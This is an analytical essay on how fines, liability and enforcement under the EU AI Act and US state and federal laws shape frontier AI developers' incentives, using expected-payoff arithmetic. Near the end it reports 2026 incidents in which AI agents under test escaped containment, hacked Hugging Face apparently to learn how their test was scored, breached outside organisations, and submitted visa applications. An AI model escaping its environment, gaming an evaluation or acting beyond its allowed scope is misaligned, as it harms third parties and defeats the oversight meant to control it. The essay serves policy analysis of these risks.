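# How regulation, liability and enforcement change the incentives of frontier AI developers

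## The developer's calculation and how law can change it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Legislatures write rules on how developers build and release models, regulators investigate developers and fine those that break the rules, and courts can order a developer to pay for harm or to stop what it is doing. Economists analyse these measures by asking how each changes a company's expected losses and gains, which are calculated by multiplying the size of each possible loss or gain by its probability and adding up the results. They call it deterrence when the prospect of a penalty or other loss changes what the company does.

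### What a developer spends, hopes to win and can lose

Training and running frontier models takes enormous amounts of computing power. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion. *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (CNA, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the company was on course to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion for computing, and by July the figure in its investor presentation was $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

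Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has purchase commitments and leases on the same scale, totaling about $895.4 billion and nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Its revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $4.59 billion in all of 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Its net loss of $104 billion over those nine months mostly reflects accounting changes in the value of convertible notes and derivatives. Anthropic lost $567 million on its operations in the third quarter.

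Investors accept these costs because they expect large profits later. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $2 trillion, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and six co-founders held stakes worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). OpenAI's valuation rose from $852 billion in March to $1.25 trillion in November, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Both valuations depend on profits that the companies have mostly not yet earned, and a lead over rivals makes those profits more likely. Developers can also have aims besides profit. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' interests against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI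 for humanity's long-term benefit, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains.

Anthropic told prospective investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause, and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). A coalition of advocacy organisations has already sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

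### A simple expression for the payoff

A developer's expected payoff from building a model is roughly

**pR − C − qF − hL**

where

- *p* is the chance that the project succeeds, for instance by producing a model good enough to win customers or a lead;
- *R* is the reward if it does, in money or in anything else the company values;
- *C* is the cost of building the model, precautions included;
- *q* is the penalty probability, the chance that a violation is detected, proved and actually punished;
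- *F* is the penalty;
- *h* is the chance that the model harms other people;
- *L* is the damages the developer actually pays if that happens, which may be far less than the harm.

In this expression, a 1% chance of losing $200 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $2 billion. Economists call a decision-maker who reasons this way risk neutral, and most of the theory below assumes risk neutrality.

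In this invented example, a project has a 50% chance of earning $100 billion and costs $30 billion. The developer cuts some corners, so it faces a 10% chance of a $10 billion fine and a 1% chance of causing harm for which it would pay $200 billion. Its expected payoff is 50 − 30 − 1 − 2, or $17 billion. Each row below changes only one thing.

| Change | Symbol | New expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
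| The legislature doubles the fine to $20 billion | F | $16 billion |
| Courts award $400 billion in damages, not $200 billion | L | $15 billion |
| Regulators punish half of violations, not a tenth | q | $13 billion |
| A tax adds 20% to the cost of the project | C | $11 billion |
| A market ban removes a fifth of the reward | R | $7 billion |
| A court order delays release and cuts the chance of success to 40% | p | $7 billion |

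The ranking depends on the numbers chosen, but where *pR* is much larger than the expected fines and damages, even a modest change to the reward or the chance of success usually matters more than doubling the penalty. None of the changes makes the project unprofitable. With everything else at its starting value, a fine would have to exceed $180 billion to do that, which is why the right size of a fine depends so heavily on how many violators escape.

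Existing spending commitments make a developer even harder to deter. Suppose the developer owes $20 billion of the $30 billion whether or not it builds the model. Abandoning the project would then lose it $20 billion, so the law would have to remove $37 billion of expected payoff before stopping became the better choice. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments suggest that a similar effect could be a real obstacle to a pause, although a developer can also use the capacity it has committed to for existing customers or perhaps rent it out.

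### Why a more careful developer may build just as much

Law can affect both a developer's care level and its activity level. The care level is how much precaution the developer takes while building and releasing models, such as testing, containment and safeguards against misuse. The activity level is how many powerful models it develops, if any, and how fast.

Suppose the developer in the example can spend an extra $1 billion on precautions that cut the chance of a fine from 10% to 2% and the chance of harm from 1% to 0.4%. With no fines or liability, its expected payoff is $20 billion without the precautions and $19 billion with them, so a company interested only in its payoff skips them. With the fine and damages in place, the expected payoff is $17 billion without the precautions and $18 billion with them, so the same company takes them. The project goes ahead in all four cases because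 every payoff is far above zero.

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell explains why even a project with a thin margin may go ahead. Under a negligence rule, someone who causes harm pays only if they took less care than the law requires, while under strict liability they pay however careful they were. In his example, a driver who is always careful never pays under negligence. When deciding whether to go out on a whim, they therefore ignore the accidents that even careful drivers sometimes cause, and they drive too much. Under strict liability they would pay for those accidents, and would drive only when the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians.

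Let *x* be the cost of proper care for each model, *H* the full harm if something goes wrong, and *h* the probability of that harm despite proper care. Under negligence, a developer keeps adding models until the benefit of one more falls to *x*. The best stopping point for society is earlier, where the benefit equals *x + hH*. Strict liability adds *hH* to the developer's costs, provided the developer can and does pay damages in full. Suppose one more carefully built model would earn the company $0.5 billion before damages, and expected damages are $0.8 billion (a 0.4% chance of $200 billion in harm). The company would build the model under negligence but not under strict liability.

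Courts could in principle close the gap by asking whether a company should have undertaken the activity at all, but they mostly don't, because answering would require a great deal of information. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, lists research and development among the kinds of conduct that a negligence standard has trouble reaching, and research and development is most of what a frontier developer does. In *The Case for AI Liability*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2025) notes that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth making in so heavy a vehicle. He predicts that they will likewise ask whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, not whether it was reasonable to build such a system at all. There are few if any decided cases on general-purpose models to test this prediction, but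 it fits how courts treat other activities.

Regulation can likewise affect either care or activity. A rule that requires certain tests changes the care a developer takes. A limit on the number or size of training runs, or a tax on each unit of computing, directly changes the amount of activity. The two effects can overlap, since a test that takes six months also slows the company down.

### Rules in advance, damages afterwards

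*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes three stages at which the law can influence a developer. Regulation can require safety practices in advance, regulators or prosecutors can punish a company that fails to follow them, and courts can make the company compensate victims if harm occurs. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, researchers at a company prompt a new model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. A regulator with a containment rule could fine the company for its weak containment before any worm escaped (*qF*), while owners of the damaged machines could sue only afterwards (*hL*).

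Regulation and liability do little without enforcement. A rule that nobody checks has a *q* of zero, and a right to damages that no victim uses has an *L* of zero. Courts often treat the breach of a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, so a company that breaks one can expect to pay more in damages as well as fines. Obeying the rule does not usually protect the company completely from liability.

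*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), which appeared in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984, sets out four considerations that determine whether liability or regulation works better.

Liability has the advantage when the company knows more about the risk than the regulator does, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company and makes it pay for any harm that results. A regulator who cannot tell risky firms from safe ones has to set a single standard for the average firm, which is too lax for the riskiest. Frontier developers know far more about their own models than most officials do, although nobody knows very much about the largest risks.

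A company cannot pay more in damages than it has, so liability becomes a weaker incentive once the possible harm exceeds the company's assets. A rule, by contrast, applies whatever the size of the harm.

Victims may not sue, either because they don't know who harmed them or because each lost too little to bother. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to help steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved.

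*Administrative cost.* The state pays for regulation all the time, and for liability only when harm occurs. But Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, so supervising them should cost little compared with supervising, say, every driver.

Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), models both the chance that a company escapes suit and its inability to pay for all the harm. In the notation used here, *L* equals the chance of a suit multiplied by the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller. If the harm is $200 billion, the company has $100 billion and victims sue half the time, *L* is only $50 billion. Precautions that cut the chance of harm from 1% to 0.4% would then spare society $1.2 billion in expected harm but save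 the company only $0.3 billion in expected damages. If they cost $1 billion, liability alone would not persuade the company to take them. In the model, it is usually best to combine regulation and liability. Regulators set a minimum standard, somewhat lower than they would need without liability, and the threat of damages leads riskier companies to exceed it. Where suits are so unlikely or assets so small that liability would lead no company to exceed the minimum, the model relies on regulation alone.

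Writers on AI disagree about whether regulation or liability is better suited to frontier models. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they had to pick one, largely because some harms are too big or too diffuse for courts to handle. Weil would rely mainly on liability. He argues that strict rules require prior agreement on how dangerous AI is, which doesn't exist, whereas liability charges companies for whatever harm occurs. His argument seems strong for fraud, hacking and other harms that happen often enough to produce cases and cost little enough for developers to pay. It is much weaker for a single disaster that costs more than a developer's assets, because the developer would be charged only after the disaster and couldn't pay in full.

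### Where the calculation misleads

The analysis so far assumes that a developer estimates the odds correctly and cares about the total. Real executives may be overconfident, and in Shavell's model a company that underestimates the risk responds even less to liability. In the running example, suppose managers think harm is ten times less likely than it is. They then appear to earn $18.8 billion by being careless and $18.72 billion by taking care, so they skip precautions that the same fines and damages would have led them to take if they had estimated the risk correctly. Regulation can correct for such errors, but only if the regulator's own estimate is better.

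Executives may also act from conviction. Amodei argued in September 2026 that slowing down for even a year or two, and using the time for alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended), could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, as Moran reports. On the day of the listing he said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Such statements are easy to make, and the company's behavior when a delay costs it revenue will be a better test. If they are sincere, the company might slow down without any legal threat. But conviction can also weaken the effect of the law, because fines do little to deter someone who believes the world is safer with their own company in the lead.

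Finally, a developer may already fear the worst outcome. Anthropic warned in its filing, CBS News reports, of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and its own executives would be among the victims. A company worth $1 trillion that sees a 0.1% chance of its own destruction has an expected loss of $1 billion even without liability. That gives it some reason to be careful, but probably not enough, because the sum leaves out everyone else's losses. The threat of damages cannot add much, since a company destroyed by the disaster could not pay them. And if executives expect a rival to build the same system anyway, their fear may give them little reason to hold back.

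## Fines and the chance of having to pay them

The economist Gary Becker built his theory of law enforcement on the expected fine, *qF*, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that people compare what they would gain from an offence with the punishment they expect, and offend when the gain is larger.

Suppose a firm would gain *g* from a violation and would keep that gain even if a regulator later fined it. Obeying the rule changes nothing. Breaking it brings in *g* for certain and costs *F* with probability *q*, so the expected change in the firm's payoff is *g − qF*. A risk-neutral firm obeys only if that number is negative:

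**qF > g, which is the same as F > g/q**

Suppose skipping a safeguard is worth $500 million to a developer. If regulators punish every violation, a fine just above $500 million is enough to deter it. If they punish half, the fine has to exceed $1 billion, and if they punish one in a hundred, $50 billion. The $180 billion fine in the earlier example follows from the same rule, with *g* at $18 billion and *q* at 0.1.

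The probability of a penalty, *q*, is the product of the chances that a regulator notices a violation, can prove it once noticed, and punishes it once proven. If a regulator notices 60% of violations, can prove half of those, and punishes 70% of the ones it can prove, then *q* is 21%, and the fine for the skipped safeguard has to exceed about $2.4 billion to deter the developer. The next section covers how violations come to light.

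The simple form of Becker's condition also assumes that regulators never fine a firm that obeys. In the earlier example, $1 billion of precautions cut the chance of a fine from 10% to 2% rather than to zero, because careful companies and regulators both make mistakes. Since the precautions reduced that chance by eight percentage points, the fine would have to exceed $12.5 billion to justify them by itself. The developer took them under a $10 billion fine only because they also reduced the damages it expected to pay.

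### Why an enormous fine cannot replace detection

Inspectors and courts cost the state money, while a fine only moves money from the firm to the state. In theory, a 1% chance of a $50 billion fine deters as much as a 50% chance of a $1 billion fine and requires far less inspection. Becker's model therefore seems to imply that fines should be very large and rarely imposed, but this doesn't work well, for several reasons.

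Limited assets weaken fines just as they weaken damages. If a developer could raise at most $20 billion and regulators punish 1% of violations, its expected fine per violation cannot exceed $200 million, however large a fine the law allows. A high valuation raises this limit a little, because a company can sell new shares to pay a fine, but OpenAI and Anthropic have already promised much of their future cash to suppliers of computing power.

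Courts and officials are also reluctant to impose penalties that seem disproportionate to the offence, and a company will spend far more on lawyers to fight a ruinous fine than a modest one. So the chance of punishment, *q*, tends to fall as the fine, *F*, rises. If a legislature raises a fine from $1 billion to $10 billion and the chance of punishment drops from 50% to 4%, the expected fine falls from $500 million to $400 million. Officials may be especially hesitant to bankrupt a company if hospitals, banks or the government depend on its models.

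The economist George Stigler added another objection in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970). If minor and serious offences carry the same punishment, it gives someone who has already committed the minor one no reason to avoid the serious one. Economists call the incentive to choose the lesser offence marginal deterrence. If a late incident report and a faked safety test both led to a company-ending fine, a developer that had missed the reporting deadline would risk no greater punishment by also faking the test or destroying the records of the incident. Fines therefore have to rise with the seriousness of the violation. Because this keeps fines for minor violations well below the maximum, deterring those violations requires a high chance of punishment.

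### The fines that legislatures have set

The EU has the largest fines aimed specifically at companies that build general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for models that can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. *Article 101* of the Act sets the maximum at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover for the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for providers with turnover above €500 million. To impose a fine, the European Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. It must also share its preliminary findings with the provider and hear its response before deciding. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

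Article 101 applies the same maximum fine to companies that withhold documents, supply misleading information or refuse the Commission access to a model for evaluation. Refusing an information request can bring a fine on its own (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The equal maximum is sensible given Becker's condition, because if the fine for hiding evidence were much smaller than the fine for the violation, a guilty company would hide the evidence.

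The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99* reproduces another article of the Act, which allows fines of up to 7% of turnover or €35 million for prohibited practices. These practices are mostly particular uses of AI, such as social scoring, so they have less to do with how a developer trains its models.

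American states have set much lower penalties. California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A large frontier developer can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own published safety framework. The law is meant to reduce catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). The maximum penalty for one violation is a thousandth of that damage threshold.

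New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act penalises the same four failures. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 sets the same two amounts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an annual independent audit. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, lists failure to obtain the audit among the violations.

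California and New York both originally proposed higher maximum fines. California's legislature cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million while considering the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. An earlier version of the New York law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026), allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

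Congress has not yet set any fines for frontier developers. The accord that the heads of six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). On 24 September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. By early October, the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote on it (Mills, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, 2026). Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as eager to use those majorities. It isn't clear which bill they will advance.

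| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Enforceable since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
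| Schatz-Warner bill | Introduced in the Senate | $250,000 per violation per day |

Under the laws in the table, a developer that follows the rules pays no fine whether it trains one frontier model a year or ten, so the fines directly affect how carefully developers work, not how many models they train.

### How the fines compare with revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, Hindustan Times reported from the company's filing. Doubling that gives $32.6 billion a year, or about $62,000 a minute. A $1 million fine equals about 16 minutes of revenue, and a $3 million fine about 48 minutes. Even the $30 million fine that New York originally planned for repeat violations would have equaled about eight hours.

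The EU maximum is much larger, at 3% of $32.6 billion, or about $0.98 billion. If skipping a safeguard is worth $500 million, the maximum fine deters the company when *q* exceeds 0.5/0.98, or about 0.51. The Commission would have to detect, prove and punish slightly more than half of such violations, and impose the full 3% each time.

The $500 million is invented, and nobody has accused Anthropic of this violation. The result depends heavily on which year's revenue the Commission uses. Article 101 refers to the preceding financial year, which presumably means the year before the Commission's decision, as it does in EU competition law. Doubling revenue from the first half of 2026 gives only a rough estimate of that year's revenue. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was only about a seventh of the doubled figure, while the nine-month figure that Mint reported implies about $17 billion for the third quarter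 of 2026 alone.

| Turnover used for the maximum | Annual revenue | Maximum fine (3%) | *q* needed to deter a $500 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $0.14 billion | Impossible, since it would exceed 1 |
| First half of 2026, doubled | $32.6 billion | $0.98 billion | 0.51 |
| 2026, if the fourth quarter matches the third | $50.2 billion | $1.5 billion | 0.33 |

For a company growing this fast, the maximum fine in a 2026 decision would have been too small to deter the violation even if punishment were certain, while the maximum in a 2027 decision could be ten times larger. A developer deciding today whether to skip a safeguard should consider its turnover in the year before the Commission is likely to finish its case, and that could be several years away. The delay also weakens deterrence, because companies care less about money they may have to pay later. If a developer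 discounts future costs by 20% a year, a $0.98 billion fine three years from now counts as about $0.57 billion today, and *q* has to reach 0.88 for the fine to deter the violation.

The Commission may also impose much less than the maximum. If it fined the company a quarter of the permitted amount, about $245 million, the fine would be smaller than a $500 million gain even if the company were certain to pay it. I would treat 0.51 as optimistic for the EU rule at this level of turnover, at least for violations that save this much money.

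The state fines are far smaller than that gain. Even if punishment were certain, California would need to prove more than 500 separate violations before its penalties exceeded $500 million. New York would need to prove 168, counting $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the rest.

But many violations of the state laws would gain a developer far less than $500 million. Publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident on time takes some staff and legal work, and a company gains little by refusing unless the document would reveal something embarrassing. A likely $1 million penalty, along with the bad publicity, could be enough to make developers file the documents. The fines deter much less when a company's own framework requires it to delay a release. If a 30-day delay cost Anthropic 5% of its revenue over that period, it would lose about $134 million, many times the penalty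 for releasing the model anyway. A company can also avoid this conflict by writing a vaguer framework, since the state punishes it for breaking its own commitments.

Illinois would almost certainly notice if a developer skipped an audit required by its rule, but a high chance of detection can't make up for a fine that is smaller than the cost of complying. If a thorough audit costs $5 million and the penalty for a first failure is $1 million, a company that compared only those two numbers would skip the audit even if it were certain to pay the fine (*q* = 1). In practice, most companies would probably comply, if only to avoid a public fight with the Attorney General.

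### Turnover as a measure of what a company gains

The main attraction of the EU approach is that a fine set as a percentage of turnover grows with the company, while a fixed fine becomes trivial. This matters particularly in an industry where a company's revenue can rise tenfold in a year. But turnover is only loosely related to *g*, the gain from the violation.

Some developers belong to much larger corporate groups. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* reads the turnover in Article 101 as that of the whole group. On that reading, a developer in a group with turnover of $400 billion could be fined up to $12 billion, and the maximum fine would deter the $500 million violation even if *q* were only about 0.04. Deterring the same violation by a company with revenue of $32.6 billion, all from AI, would require a *q* about twelve times as high. Revenue from advertising or online shopping doesn't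 make a model more dangerous, but it does enable the group to pay a larger fine.

At the other extreme, investors might value a laboratory with no products yet at $30 billion because they think it could reach a major breakthrough first. Because 3% of its revenue is zero, its maximum fine would be the fixed €15 million. American state laws have the same gap. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains that New York and California define a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers in New York also have to report critical safety incidents, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, but section 1427 sets penalties only for large ones.

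A developer can also gain from a violation without selling anything, for instance by using an untested model internally to speed up research on the next one. A New York proposal known as RAISE Act 2.0 would partly address this. It would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. Spending is probably a better sign than revenue of whether a company is working at the frontier, though companies may argue about which spending counts.

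### Counting by the day and by the violation

The Schatz-Warner bill would multiply its $250,000 fine by the number of violations and the number of days. One violation that lasted a year would cost up to $91 million. A single violation would take 2,000 days, or nearly five and a half years, to reach $500 million. Ten violations at once would reach that amount in 200 days.

Other proposals have higher daily rates. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House discussion draft, would allow fines of up to $1 million per day for violations of its safety requirements, according to Roll Call (2026). It would also block state laws on AI development for three years, as Mills reports, and so would probably replace the state fines described above with larger federal ones. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would set a minimum of $1 million per day, according to the text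 on Congress.wiki. RAISE Act 2.0 would allow $1 million per day for a first violation and $3 million per day for later ones, and PYMNTS calculates that a repeat violation could cost $90 million over 30 days. Over a full year, the $3 million rate would come to about $1.1 billion, slightly more than the EU maximum in the Anthropic example.

A daily fine suits violations that a company can end, because the developer weighs each day's gain from continuing against that day's expected fine. Doubling Anthropic's first-half revenue to estimate the full year gives about $89 million a day, so a daily fine of $250,000 is 0.28% of its revenue and one of $3 million is about 3.4%. If withdrawing an unsafe feature would cost 1% of revenue and the fine were certain, the company would keep the feature under the smaller fine and withdraw it under the larger one. A lump-sum fine, once incurred, gives the company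 no such incentive to stop, because continuing the violation doesn't increase the fine.

The effect of a daily fine also depends on when it starts. If it runs from the first day of the violation, a company that hides the violation for two years owes two years of fines if caught, which partly makes up for the lower chance of being caught. If it runs only from the day the regulator sends a notice, the company can keep everything it gained before then. A daily fine may also do little to deter short violations. A developer that releases a model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned) for anyone to download can't take them back, so a court would have to decide whether the violation lasted one day or is still going on.

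Existing state daily penalties are tiny. New York charges $1,000 per day for failing to file disclosures, according to AI Law Wiki. That is about one second of Anthropic's revenue. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* describes daily penalties for missed disclosure deadlines in Illinois.

Neither California's nor New York's penalty section defines what counts as one violation. Suppose a company's framework promises ten tests for every new model, and the company releases six models without doing any of them. A court could count this as one violation, six or sixty. In California the maximum fine would be $1 million, $6 million or $60 million. In New York it would be $1 million, $16 million or $178 million, if the court applied the higher maximum for later violations to all but the first. The first cases may therefore affect the size of these fines as much as the legislatures did.

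### Penalties on individual executives

A fine on a company falls on its shareholders, most of whom had no part in the decision. Executives who own shares bear some of it, but usually not much. If a $1 billion fine reduced Anthropic's $2 trillion value by $1 billion, the founders' stakes of nearly $150 billion would lose about $75 million in total, or 0.05%. An executive who expected a large bonus for releasing a model before a rival might easily accept that risk.

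Becker's condition applies to people as well as companies. If an executive gains *b* from a violation and faces a loss of *S* with probability *q*, the penalty deters them when *qS* exceeds *b*. The loss can come from a fine, a ban from running companies or a prison sentence. Founders with billions of dollars may barely notice a fine, and companies or insurers often reimburse executives for fines unless the law forbids it. Nobody can reimburse time in prison, and most people are probably much more afraid of a small chance of prison than a risk-neutral calculation would suggest.

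The penalty provisions in the EU, California and New York apply to providers or developers and set no fines for the executives who run them. RAISE Act 2.0 would require a senior officer to certify the company's filings, PYMNTS reports. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 has a similar rule for American financial reports, and a chief executive who knowingly certifies a false one can go to prison for up to ten years. Certification makes it easier to show who was responsible and gives the signer a reason to check what their staff have written. But if false certification carries no personal penalty, the requirement's effect depends mostly on the officer's conscience and reputation. Representative Ro Khanna has called for criminal penalties for companies, according to Semafor. Since a company can't go to prison, such a penalty may amount to another fine plus the stigma of a conviction.

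Personal penalties also have drawbacks. Prosecutors have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and dozens of people in a large company may have contributed to the decision to release a model, so *q* could be very low. Executives could protect themselves by avoiding written warnings or by letting a junior colleague sign instead. Some capable and cautious people might refuse the job, leaving it to those who worry less about the risk. These problems seem smallest where the duty is simple and the responsible person is obvious, as with a signed statement that the company ran certain tests. They are much larger for a broad duty to build safe models, because even experts may disagree about whether a decision was reckless.

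## Finding out what developers do

A legislature can raise a fine with a single vote, but raising the probability of a penalty, *q*, takes longer because it depends on inspectors, records, courts and political will.

In the earlier example, where a regulator noticed 60% of violations and could prove half of those, *q* was 0.21. To punish a violation, officials have to pursue the case and win a penalty that survives an appeal. If they pursued only half of the cases they could prove but won every one, *q* would be 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.15. If courts then threw out a fifth of the penalties, *q* would fall to 0.12. The table shows the fine needed to deter a violation worth $500 million, assuming courts uphold every penalty.

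| Noticed | Proved | Pursued | *q* | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 50% | 0.15 | $3.3 billion |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | $2.0 billion |
| 100% | 90% | 50% | 0.45 | $1.1 billion |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.51 | $0.98 billion |

Because the probabilities at each stage multiply, a regulator that notices every violation but pursues only half of the cases it can prove cannot get *q* above 0.5. The last row matches the EU's maximum fine in the earlier Anthropic example, so the Commission would need to succeed about 80% of the time at each of the three stages for that fine to deter the violation.

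### Getting information out of a developer

Outsiders can see very little of a training run or an internal test, because the developer holds the logs, the internal messages and the model itself. Governments therefore rely on tools that make the company, its staff or its auditors disclose what they know.

A duty to report incidents helps officials notice problems they weren't looking for. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. These duties work only if the developer knows about the incident and the law's definition covers it.

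Outside auditors can read test results and logs that officials don't have time to read, which helps officials notice and prove violations. Illinois requires an annual audit. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, says the AI Act requires developers of very capable models to have external experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But an auditor who wants the developer to rehire them has a reason to write a mild report. A draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress would partly address this. Evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and have to tell it about certain imminent risks within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

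Employees may know about a skipped test or an ignored warning that no auditor would find. The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, runs an anonymous inbox for engineers, contractors and others who work with a provider. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* explains that they can also answer follow-up questions anonymously. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its provider too, but not anonymously, and many will hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on. SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But if only five people knew about a decision, the company can probably guess which of them reported it.

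Once officials suspect something, a compulsory request for information can help them prove it. How useful the request is depends on whether officials ask the right questions and whether the company kept the records.

A regulator can also test a model itself instead of relying on the developer's account. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that three advocacy organisations and a group of researchers and members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders in November. They wrote that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including claims about computing use and test results.

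All of this takes staff. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), the AI Office had 145 people in July, including 34 on its compliance team and 38 on its safety team. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more people, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy organisation, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems right, since the same team also has to follow up with dozens of smaller providers about their paperwork.

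### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. ECO reports that more than 700 agents took part. Help Net Security says they were looking for the answers to the test, but METR, an independent research group, concluded in August that they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

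The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations during security tests, after a configuration error left supposedly isolated environments connected to the internet.

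The public learned of these and later incidents from developers, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators, according to GovAI's September policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after outside researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

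An attack on a technology company with its own security staff is also unusually easy to notice. An Anthropic model under test submitted a visa application through the State Department's public website in May and 19 more in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the government in October. The department processed none of the applications, but for about five months nobody in government seems to have known that an AI model had submitted the first one.

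California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls counts only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer could therefore lose control of hundreds of agents without having to report it to California. GovAI recommends also requiring reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use.

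### From a request to a fine in the EU

OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, GovAI notes. The AI Office could not yet demand more, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

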